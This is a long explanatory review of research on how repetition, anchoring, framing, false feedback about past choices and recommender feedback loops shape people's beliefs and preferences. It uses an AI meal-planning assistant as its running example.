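Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it weakens the effect of repetition more than almost anything else. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with claims about products from invented brands. In one experiment, 527 people only read the claims, and about a minute later they rated repeated claims truer than new ones. In another, 519 people rated the truth of each claim as they first read it, and the effect disappeared.

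This protection has limits. Nieman Lab reports that in the psychologist Nadia Brashier's work, the same technique helped only when people already knew something about the subject. But it also helped with Bell and colleagues' invented brands, which nobody could have known anything about, so knowledge can't always be necessary. Perhaps the participants in that study remembered the verdict they had given a minute earlier. That would fit the finding that the benefit disappears when the test comes a week later. Someone who asks in week one whether protein really keeps people full may have lost most of the benefit by week two, unless they ask again.

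Warning people that some statements are false made no significant difference to the effect of repetition in Ye and colleagues' analysis, and paying people for accuracy did not remove the effect. Telling people that a particular statement is false reversed it. Feedback after the exposure seemed to work best and simple labels hardly worked, though there were only a few results for each kind of cue. An assistant could give such feedback only if it knew its claim was false, in which case it would presumably not repeat the claim.

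### When it is reasonable to believe a repeated claim

So far this looks like a flaw in human judgement. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that it is often sensible. Suppose a source makes many statements, and any given true statement is α times as likely to come up as any given false one. In a simplified version of their model, someone who has heard a claim n times should believe it to this degree:

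odds that it is true ≈ odds before hearing it × αⁿ

If α is 2 and the claim at first seemed equally likely to be true or false, one hearing should raise belief from 50% to 67%, two hearings to 80% and five to 97%. The increases shrink, as they do in the experiments. If the source never made mistakes, one hearing would make the claim certain and repetition would add nothing. If the source mostly told falsehoods, α would be below 1 and each repetition should lower belief.

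Orchinik and colleagues tested that last prediction on almost 5,000 people. Everyone saw the same six headlines, half of them true, mixed with ten others. The six were repeated later. Of the other ten, nine were true for one group and nine were false for the other. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that the effect was substantially smaller in the mostly false group, where most people did not show it at all and some believed repeated headlines less. In a further study with statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, trust in the speaker predicted the size of the effect better than how plausible or familiar the statement was.

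Bell and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were just as susceptible to repetition when 60% of the product claims they saw were labelled as advertising as when 20% were. Whether a particular claim carried the label hardly mattered either. These results need not conflict with those of Orchinik and colleagues, who found effects of at most about four points on a 100-point scale. Bell and colleagues had a tenth as many people, so they could have missed a small difference. Advertisements are also biased without being plainly false, and people may adjust for a source that is obviously unreliable but not for one that is merely biased.

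The rational account is harder to apply to an AI assistant. The assistant is usually right, so a user who has had good answers about recipes, tax forms and train times has good reason to set α well above 1. But the formula assumes that the source chooses afresh each time. If the assistant recommends protein in week five because the same model received much the same request, or because its memory of week four contains the claim, it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so the repetition is no further evidence. A user who treats the five remarks as independent becomes 97% confident when they should have stayed at 67%. The repetition would be informative if the assistant checked the research anew every week, or if its errors were random slips that seldom recurred, but users can rarely tell which kind of repetition they are getting.

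Pillai and Fazio's other experiments show that people are poor at distinguishing a claim repeated by one person from a claim made by several. In one, 229 people saw headlines beside photographs of those who had supposedly shared them. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person and others with three different people. On the six-point scale, headlines from one person averaged 3.81, those from three people 3.79 and new ones 3.66. People remembered slightly different numbers of sharers for the two kinds of headline, but on average they recalled 1.92 sharers for headlines that only one person had shared. In a third experiment, with 227 people, the three sharers also worded the claim differently, as independent witnesses might, and having three sharers again made no difference.

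The participants in that last experiment also estimated how many social media users would believe each headline. They said 56% for new headlines, 60% for headlines that one person had repeated and 60% for those that three people had shared. Repetition by one person therefore made a claim seem more widely accepted as well as truer. This is a problem for the view that people weigh repetition rationally, since three sources should count for more than one. Orchinik and colleagues could reply that keeping track of sources is hard work and that judging by repetition alone is right often enough. That may be so for news from many outlets, but it is less reassuring for someone who gets most of their dietary advice from one assistant. Pillai and Fazio used only true headlines shared by strangers, and they suggest that people might keep track of a source they know better.

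People sometimes resist repeated claims. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits reduced poverty appeared up to seven times in the interview. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust and belief. The meal planner is less likely to react this way, because a passing remark once a week from a system with nothing obvious to sell doesn't look much like a campaign.

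### From belief to preference

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user every Sunday that "this diet suits people like you". This creates a preference only if repetition makes the remark more believable, the belief makes the diet more attractive, and the attraction affects what the user chooses.

Researchers have thoroughly tested the effect of repetition on belief for trivia, headlines and product claims. They have also tested it for statements that nobody can verify, such as opinions, where Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 from a small number of results. It is still an inference that the effect holds when an AI assistant makes a claim about the user. Users can check such a claim against their own experience, such as whether they were hungry again by ten o'clock. Judging by the climate experiments, contrary evidence would lower their overall belief in the claim, but repetition would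 still increase it.

The evidence that belief leads to attraction is weaker. Hassan and Barber cite advertising research in which people rated a product's quality higher after repeated advertisements, and a meta-analysis in which attitudes improved for up to about ten exposures and then declined. But an advertisement repeats the name and pictures along with the claim, so the gain may come from mere exposure. Bell and colleagues measured belief in their product claims but not whether anyone wanted the products. Kanwal and Tran's earlier research with students shows that preferences can rest on beliefs, but the students' beliefs did not come from controlled repetition.

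Evidence about choices is thinner still. One finding is that people are more willing to share headlines they have seen before. Hassan and Barber also point to Fox News in early 2020, when the presenter Sean Hannity played down COVID-19 while Tucker Carlson warned about it. Among viewers aged 55 and over, a one-standard-deviation higher viewership of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with 34% more deaths in early April. But the two programmes differed in what they claimed, not just in how often they claimed it. None of this research follows the same people from a repeated claim to a belief and then to a choice.

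If the whole chain holds, each step probably passes on only part of the previous step's effect. A week after a single exposure, Henderson and colleagues' participants rated repeated statements 4.41 on a seven-point truth scale, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and both ratings are close to "not sure". An effect of that size could change what someone who is nearly indifferent eats for dinner, and a week of dinners would also show them whether protein keeps them full. Repetition should have less effect with a claim like "law suits people like you", just as mere exposure should have less effect on career choices. But that claim is much harder to check, because a student may need several years in the job to find out whether it was true.

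## How anchors, frames and false feedback produce consistent choices

Repeated suggestions change liking and belief gradually, but psychologists and economists have also shifted people's choices with a single intervention, such as an arbitrary number, a particular wording or a false report of what the person chose earlier. Later choices are often consistent with the shifted one, so someone who saw only those later choices would probably conclude that the person had a stable preference all along.

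### An arbitrary number and the orderly prices that follow

People who consider a number, called an anchor, just before making a judgement tend to give an answer close to it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used anchors to test whether people know what things are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could commit them to a real purchase.

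Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, and students in the bottom fifth offered $16.09, although the digits have no bearing on the keyboard's value. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they valued more, but not how much they valued either.

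Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A shopper might consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 reasonable for the better one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, that price is within her range, so something irrelevant can decide her answer. But once she has said yes, the better wine must be worth more than $25 to her. She treats her first answer as a precedent and keeps later answers consistent with it. A person who remembered every past choice and always followed this logic would never contradict themselves, even if the first choice had been an accident.

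The students might not have known what keyboards cost, so the researchers turned to an experience with no market price, a high-pitched scream played over headphones. Everyone heard it before pricing it. The researchers first asked each person whether they would listen again for a certain sum, which served as the anchor, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. In three of the four experiments below, a computer then drew a random price. If it was higher than the person's own, they heard the noise and received the computer's price, so their best strategy was to answer honestly. The other experiment used an auction.

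| What people priced | People | Low and high anchor | Average price after the low anchor | Average price after the high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 60 seconds of noise | 132, some with no anchor | 10¢ and 50¢ | 39.8¢ | 59.6¢ |
| 100 to 600 seconds of noise | 90 | social security digits below and above the median | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 30 seconds of noise, by auction | 53 | 10¢ and $1 | 38¢ | $1.32 |
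| The first of three different noises | 44 | 10¢ and 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 72.8¢ |

In the experiment with 132 people, prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise, averaging 28¢ for 10 seconds, 49¢ for 30 seconds and 66¢ for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were about the same whatever the anchor. An economist who knew only how prices rose with duration might have concluded that people had settled preferences. Yet the gap between groups with different anchors was no smaller after nine rounds of pricing. In the auction, bids within each group grew more alike over time, but the groups did not converge. Seeing other people's bids seems to have strengthened the effect of the arbitrary anchor, since everyone in the room had started from the same one.

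Ariely and colleagues also tested whether later anchors could undo the first. One group saw anchors of 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢ in that order, each with a different noise, and another group saw them in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three numbers, so they should have asked for similar amounts if they treated the numbers as information. But the group that started with 90¢ and ended with 10¢ still asked for 63¢ on average, while the group that started with 10¢ and ended with 90¢ asked for 45¢. If an assistant's suggestions worked like this, its default in week one could affect a user's choices more than anything it proposed in week four.

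In the experiment with longer noises, however, the anchor didn't change how people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or discovering that they had bought spoiled milk. Nor did anchors significantly affect whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. But the effect isn't confined to money. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise for various lengths of time. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen to 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would listen to 162. An anchor therefore seems to fix the rate at which people trade one thing for another, without changing how they feel about the thing in general. An assistant that opens with "shall we aim for 120 grams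 of protein a day?" could influence every later target the user sets, without changing whether the user prefers chicken to pasta.

### How well the anchoring result has held up

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment on 10 to 60 seconds of noise with 116 students in Bologna. Those with the 50-cent anchor asked for 25.2 cents on average, and those with the 10-cent anchor 19.6. The 29% gap was about half the original one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with about 0.94 in the original. It also depended on counting every price above 100 cents as 101, as the original study had done. Without that rule, the two groups' averages were almost identical.

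Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) replied that the new experiment was too imprecise to show that the effect was small, since its results were compatible with no effect and with one of 0.64 standard deviations. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. They also pointed out that Simonsohn gets the social security result every year with students in class. Maniadis and colleagues call their own evidence inconclusive, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The original study's data are lost, so nobody can recheck it.

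*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on anchoring in all kinds of judgement. High anchors raised answers by 0.83 standard deviations relative to low ones, and the effect remained large after a correction for unpublished failures. But it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake. Both conditions apply to the social security experiments, which are the strongest evidence that a wholly arbitrary number can set a price. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) likewise describes earlier results as inconsistent for preferences but robust for estimates of fact.

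Ariely and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much a random number affects real purchases. But users have some reason to take an assistant's suggestion as advice, as they do the star rating shown beside a film, and a number they take as advice is likely to move them more than one they know is meaningless. This makes it more reasonable for users to follow the anchor, but the starting point is just as arbitrary if the assistant picked it because it was a popular default.

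### The same outcome described in two ways

How a question describes the options, which psychologists call its frame, can also shift a choice. If 90 of every 100 patients are alive a month after an operation, a doctor can say that 90% survive or that 10% die. Both statements give the same information, but in classic experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a treatment more when they heard about survival than when they heard about mortality. A meal plan can also be framed in two ways, as meeting a protein target on five nights out of seven or as missing it on two.

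An anchor needs the person to remember an earlier answer and build on it. A frame can produce consistency without any memory, provided that the system uses it every time. In a simple model, a user's leaning towards a suggestion on occasion t is

yₜ = v + f + eₜ

where v is how much the user favours the option under neutral wording, f is the push from the frame, and eₜ is the mood of the day, which varies at random. The user accepts when yₜ is above zero. If the wording never changes, f is the same on every occasion, so the answers vary only because of mood.

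Suppose the user mildly dislikes high-protein plans, with v = −1, the assistant's wording adds 3, and moods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The user then accepts on 98% of Sundays, and the chance of five acceptances in a row is 89%. With neutral wording, the same user would accept on only 16% of Sundays. From answers to the original wording, the assistant can't distinguish this user from one with v = 2 and no push from the frame, because only the sum of v and f affects what it observes. The numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. More Sundays would improve the estimate of the sum without helping to separate v from f, but asking the same question with the opposite framing could help.

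The model assumes that v exists, which may be too strong an assumption. Kanwal and Tran review decision research in which people often assemble a preference only when someone asks for it, and what they express varies with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. On this view, asking is itself an intervention, and no wording is neutral. Some answers still barely depend on the wording. Someone who would refuse the operation on religious grounds would do so however the doctor described it. In the model, this person's v is so far from zero that no plausible frame could change the decision. The meal planner has no strong views about dinner, so their v is much closer to the range where wording matters.

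A frame can stay constant without anyone planning it, because the same model, with the same instructions and the same notes about a user, will tend to describe an option in similar terms every week. If those notes include "prefers high-protein meals", the assistant is even more likely to present a lentil stew as a source of protein and a risotto as low in protein.

### Defending a choice that one did not make

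Anchors and frames affect a choice before the person makes it, while a false report of the choice can change what people say about themselves afterwards. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over a photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of these trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face as if it were the one the person had chosen.

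People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% when later reports were included. Switches between very different faces were no easier to detect than switches between similar ones. More time to decide helped, but immediate detection never rose above 27%, even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

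Independent raters compared people's explanations for switched photographs with their explanations for real choices, and found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. Some people justified their "choice" with a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they preferred dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the switched photograph was not smiling, so their real preference sometimes still influenced their explanation. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice. However, the task had low stakes, and most people have no settled views about strangers' faces.

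Political opinions are a harder test, because people have usually argued about them before. In two experiments reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked people for their views on current political issues, then secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Some people only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. People corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them. Strandberg also concludes in a 2020 thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, that inventing reasons plays an important part in the change. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that political views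 can be stable in everyday life but flexible once people start to argue for them.

Some AI memories create similar conditions without any intent to deceive. The experiment with simulated histories showed that personal agents can store a proposal the user ignored as a confirmed fact about the user. If the assistant later remarks that "you decided to cut down on carbs", the user has received false feedback about their own choice. The political experiments suggest that people correct such errors about half the time. If the assistant then asks why they decided this, perhaps to give better advice, it is asking for the kind of explanation that seems to make the false answer stick. Unlike the participants in these experiments, though, the user can check the chat history.

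### Labels that a suggestion implies

People can also learn something about themselves from what a system selects for them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied advertisements that companies select according to a person's browsing. People who believed that an advertisement reflected their own online behaviour came to see themselves as having the trait it implied. Someone shown an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product, for instance, might see themselves as greener. This change in self-image made them more interested in buying the product and affected related behaviour, such as giving to an environmental charity.

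Targeted advertisements have this effect because they work as implied labels. Readers infer that someone has looked at their behaviour and concluded that they are a certain kind of person, which an ordinary advertisement for the same product doesn't imply. The effect appeared only when the label had some plausible connection with the person's past behaviour, so targeting probably can't make just anyone an environmentalist, but it can turn a slight tendency into part of how people describe themselves.

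Assistants often make the label explicit, as when a suggestion begins with "since you like high-protein meals". The label easily passes the plausibility test for the meal planner, who has accepted five such meals. Once people start to think of themselves as eating that way, they have a reason other than taste or beliefs about hunger to keep accepting the plans.

### When sorting people by their choices looks like a change

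The usual evidence that choosing something makes people like it more comes from experiments in which people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) showed that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change.

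Suppose 100 people each rate both grilled chicken and pasta 6 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, and fifty of these people would usually rate chicken 7 and pasta 5, while the other fifty would usually do the opposite. Each person now chooses the dish they like better, then rates both again. The chosen dishes average 7 and the rejected dishes average 5, although nobody's liking has changed. The gap looks like an effect of choosing because the first ratings did not show people's existing preferences and the second ratings are sorted by choice.

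Chen and Risen checked this by asking some participants to rank the items twice before they chose. When the researchers sorted those rankings by the later choice, the gap still appeared between the first ranking and the second. The choice could not have caused it, because participants had not yet chosen. To show that choosing changes preferences, researchers therefore have to find a larger gap when the choice comes between the two rankings than when it comes after both.

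This artefact affects the claim that choosing an option makes people value it more, and that this happens mostly when their initial preference is weak. A single rating captures weak or uncertain preferences least well, so the artefact should be largest in the same cases. Chen and Risen do not show that the real effect is zero, and their criticism applies less to experiments with false feedback, in which the researcher decides which option people will believe they chose. Even there, analysing only the people who missed the switch could bring the problem back, since they may have had the weakest preferences to begin with.

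It is easy to make the same mistake with product data. A company might compare users who accepted high-protein plans for five weeks with users who turned them down, and find that the first group's ratings of such meals rose while the other group's fell. The plans may have changed people's tastes. But it is equally possible that users who were always going to like the meals kept accepting the plans, and that the ratings in week one were too crude to tell the two groups apart.

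## How recommender systems shape the preferences they measure

Product data can also mislead when they come from a single user whose tastes never change. The cause is exposure bias, which is why the meal planner's record had no response to a risotto. In a recommender system, this bias can start small and grow very large, because the system uses the record to choose what to show next.

### One user and two topics

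Suppose an app shows videos on two topics, A and B, and a user clicks on 30% of the videos they see on each. If the app shows them 600 videos on A and 400 on B, perhaps because A was popular that month, they will click on 180 on A and 120 on B. The user has no preference between the topics, but anyone who reads only the click log would conclude that they prefer A, because 60% of their clicks went to it.

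In general,

A's share of clicks = (a × p) / (a × p + b × q)

where a and b are the numbers of items shown on A and B, and p and q are the chances that the user clicks on one. When p and q are equal they cancel, and A's share of the clicks is simply A's share of the items shown. The 60% is a fact about the app.

The next month's clicks depend on how the app uses the log. If it divides the next 1,000 items in proportion to past clicks, it will again show 600 items on A and 400 on B and get about 180 and 120 clicks. An analyst would see the same 60% every month, which looks just like a stable preference. If the app instead shows only the leading topic, the next month brings 300 clicks on A and none on B, for a running total of 480 to 120, or 80% for A. After ten such months the total is 3,180 to 120 and A's share is 96%, although the user is still indifferent between the two topics.

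Dividing clicks by items shown would reveal this, since the rate is 30% for both topics. But the figure for B comes from 400 items that the user saw ten months ago. If the user has since become keen on B, the app cannot detect the change.

Click rates fairly compare a user's interest in topics A and B only if the app presents both equally well. People click more on items near the top of a list. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates this by giving the nth item a weight of n^−0.8, so the tenth item has about a sixth of the first item's weight. If items on A usually appear at the top and items on B further down, even a user who likes both topics equally will click on A at a higher rate.

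Now suppose that ten months of A do affect the user, who now clicks on 36% of items on A but still only 30% on B. The app shows 500 items on each, in equally good positions, and gets 180 clicks on A and 150 on B. Correcting for exposure no longer removes the difference, because the user's response to A has changed, and the app caused that change. If the app had started with 600 items on B, B would now be ahead for the same reason. Even a perfect statistical correction recovers only how the user responds today, so it can't distinguish this user from one who had always clicked on 36% of items on A.

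Even the rise to 36% doesn't prove that the user likes topic A more. After ten months the app has far more data on which items about A get clicks, so it may have become better at choosing them.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Researchers have used simulated users to study what happens when a recommender repeatedly learns from behaviour that it influenced. They set the users' true tastes, so they can easily see any gap between those tastes and the recorded behaviour. But the results depend on how the researchers assume people behave.

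Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes never change. Their 100 simulated users each attached a fixed value to every item, and could judge about 98% of that value before trying it. Ten new items appeared in each round. Each user then picked one item they had not had before, and was more likely to pick items they valued or that the recommender ranked highly. They compared four common kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or patterns across all users, with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's true values.

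The similarity of two users' behaviour was measured as the number of items both had picked divided by the number at least one had picked. Two users who each picked ten items, with five in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. When a recommender was trained only once, after 50 rounds, similar users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level they would have reached with ideal recommendations. When it was retrained every round for 90 rounds, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have. This extra similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who did worst relative to the ideal tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbour.

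Someone who saw only the logs would have concluded that people's interests were converging, although nobody's interests had changed. The finding about value is less general than the finding about convergence, because users who can already judge 98% of an item's worth have little to learn from a recommender, and people choosing a film or a restaurant usually know much less.

### Simulated users whose tastes change

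Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed that clicking changes what people like. Their simulated user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the chance of a click is

1 / (1 + e^−μ)

so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance and an interest of 1 means a 73% chance. Each time the user clicks on the item, μ changes by a small step δ, and each time the user ignores it, μ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

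For an item with δ = 0.01 and μ = 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and ignores the item 27% of the time, so interest rises by an average of about 0.0046 per showing. With μ = −1, it falls by the same amount. On average, interest therefore moves away from zero, and it moves faster the further it has gone. Starting from a 73% chance of a click, it takes about 280 showings to reach 95%.

Jiang and colleagues used a model to compare five ways of choosing which five items to show a user at each of 5,000 steps. Random choice changed the user's interests most slowly. Two standard algorithms that learn from clicks changed them faster, and a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the top five was faster than those. A recommender that knew which interests would grow most changed them fastest. In this model, accuracy doesn't protect users from having their interests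 changed, because an accurate recommender shows them what they are most likely to click on, and each click makes the next one more likely.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that interests eventually reach extremes under what they describe as mild conditions. Their weaker theorem requires little more than that a high interest can always rise further and a low one can always fall further. It would cover a person whose interest in something nearly always returns to its usual level, because over an unlimited time a rare run of chance changes in one direction would still take it arbitrarily far. Their stronger theorem, under which interest goes to an extreme and stays there, requires a steady average push outwards. Studies of repeated exposure suggest that tedium would often remove that push, at least for a single item. Jiang and colleagues note that how real interests change is usually unknown.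 As a remedy, they propose continually adding new items, so that no item has to appear indefinitely.

People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to a recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to allow for this by comparing each recommender with random recommendations, which they used to approximate having no recommender. In their simulation, random recommendations left users' preferences fairly spread out. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove preferences to a single point, in the opposite direction from their drift under random recommendations. A recommender that considered only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues add that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

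### Simulations that start from real purchases

More recent simulations base their simulated users on real purchase histories and retrain the recommender every month, as a company might. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate 24 months of shopping. It varies the share of purchases for which customers follow the recommender, from none to all.

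The more customers followed recommendations, the more evenly each person spread their purchases across products. An index of how concentrated each person's purchases were fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. With most algorithms, however, customers as a group became more concentrated on a few popular products. Whether customers grew more alike depended heavily on the algorithm. With the same customers and starting data, the average overlap between two customers' purchases rose by up to 110% under one algorithm and fell by up to 33% under another, so it is hard to generalize about how recommender systems affect people's behaviour.

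The group revised part of this account four months later. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm with eight recommenders, again for 24 months. At the end, people who followed more recommendations generally had more varied consumption, clearly so for music but only mildly for shopping. But within each group, individual variety fell month by month throughout the simulation, and the researchers conclude that the apparent gain was illusory.

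That conclusion may be too strong. The decline appeared at every simulated level of reliance on the recommender, including zero, and recommendations cannot have narrowed the choices of users who never followed any. A more likely cause is how the simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of the options they consider are things they have bought or played before and another 40% are things that are popular with everyone. Comparing users who follow recommendations with users who don't at the same point in time is a better way to measure the recommender's effect, and in that comparison recommendations mostly increased individual variety.

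The evidence on collective concentration is more consistent, at least for shopping. With one algorithm, an index of concentration that runs from 0 (all products sell equally) to 1 (one product accounts for all sales) rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. In one set of example products, coffee sold 36% more when customers followed 80% of recommendations than when they followed 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. The changes for music were much smaller, partly because listeners mostly returned to artists they already played.

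### Displayed ratings and the ratings people give

Experiments on people can test some of what the simulations assume. They may find changes in behaviour (what people do), attitude (the opinions they report) or taste (what they would favour if no system were prompting them). Separating these makes the results easier to compare, because an experiment that finds one kind of change has not necessarily found the others.

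Many recommenders show users a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this four stars", and later ask for their own. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier rating. When they saw a prediction one point above or below it, their new ratings tended to move towards the prediction. They had seen the films some time before, though, so they may have used the prediction to fill in a faded memory. Users could also detect systems that manipulated predictions.

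*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) avoided this difficulty by asking people about something they had just seen. An earlier workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, had described the designs and results of the three laboratory experiments. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a made-up rating of 1.5 or 4.5, presented as a recommender's prediction. The researchers told some participants that the recommender was still in its early stages and that its prediction was tentative.

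| Rating on the screen | When it appeared | Description of the recommender | People | Average rating given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | before the episode | ordinary | 31 | 3.48 |
| 4.5 | after the episode | ordinary | 28 | 3.43 |
| 4.5 | before the episode | early, tentative | 31 | 3.08 |
| none | – | – | 29 | 3.22 |
| 1.5 | before the episode | early, tentative | 29 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | after the episode | ordinary | 29 | 2.88 |
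| 1.5 | before the episode | ordinary | 29 | 2.78 |

When an ordinary recommender showed its prediction before an episode, ratings were about 0.7 points higher after a high prediction than after a low one. When the prediction appeared after the episode, the gap was nearly 0.6 points, and the timing made no significant difference. A prediction seen after the episode can't have changed how much people enjoyed it, so it probably changed only the rating they reported. When people thought the recommender was unreliable, the gap shrank to a quarter of a point and was no longer statistically significant. In the earlier experiments on arbitrary prices, by contrast, people had been influenced by numbers from their own social security cards.

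In another experiment, 197 people each watched an episode of a show that a working recommender had picked for them. The researchers showed each person the recommender's true prediction of their rating, a number 1.5 points above or below it, or no prediction. People who saw the high number rated the show 0.40 points higher on average than people who saw the true prediction, and those who saw the low number rated it 0.12 points lower. Showing the true prediction had no effect, since ratings were 0.13 points above it when people saw it and 0.14 points above it when they saw no prediction.

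In the remaining experiment, 61 people read jokes alongside predicted ratings that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points. On average, their own ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point of shift. Across individuals, the correlation between shift and rating averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction.

These ratings go back into the recommender as data. Suppose a viewer would have given a show 3 stars, but the system predicts 4. Going by the average for the jokes, the viewer will give it about 3.35. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 points instead of 1, so the system looks more accurate than it is, and its next predictions rely on a rating it partly caused. None of the three experiments lasted longer than a single session, and Adomavicius and colleagues did not test whether people who had seen a high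 prediction were more likely to choose the same show later.

### Turning feed algorithms off and on

The largest experiments concern political opinions on social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and academic researchers changed the feeds of consenting American users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But the change had no significant effect on how far apart people were on political issues, how they felt about the other party, how much they knew about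 politics, or other key attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the same election that left the ranking in place but reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. Their answers did not measurably change on any of eight preregistered measures, including ideological extremity, views of the candidates and belief in false claims.

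With samples of this size, the two experiments make large effects over three months unlikely, but they are less conclusive about what the ordinary algorithm does. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during the study period, so people in the comparison group may have seen less misinformation than usual. Both experiments also altered the feeds of people who had mostly used a ranked feed for years, and three months may not be long enough to undo any influence that feed had already had on their opinions.

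*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) supports this last concern. The experiment randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

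The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news media, and people who saw this content began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because people kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still reached them. Anyone who later looked at the accounts such a user followed would take them for the part of the feed the user had chosen. The explanation is plausible, but people who had been using the chronological feed may differ from other users in how easily they change their minds, which could account for some of the difference.

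Experiments on video recommendations have looked for filter bubbles, in which a system shows people more and more of what they already agree with. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people and 31,000 recorded interactions, on a site built to resemble YouTube. The site played real YouTube videos, and the researchers altered YouTube's own recommendations to make them politically balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy. Two of the researchers, Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart, had also worked on the simulation that held tastes fixed, so that recommendations changed only behaviour.

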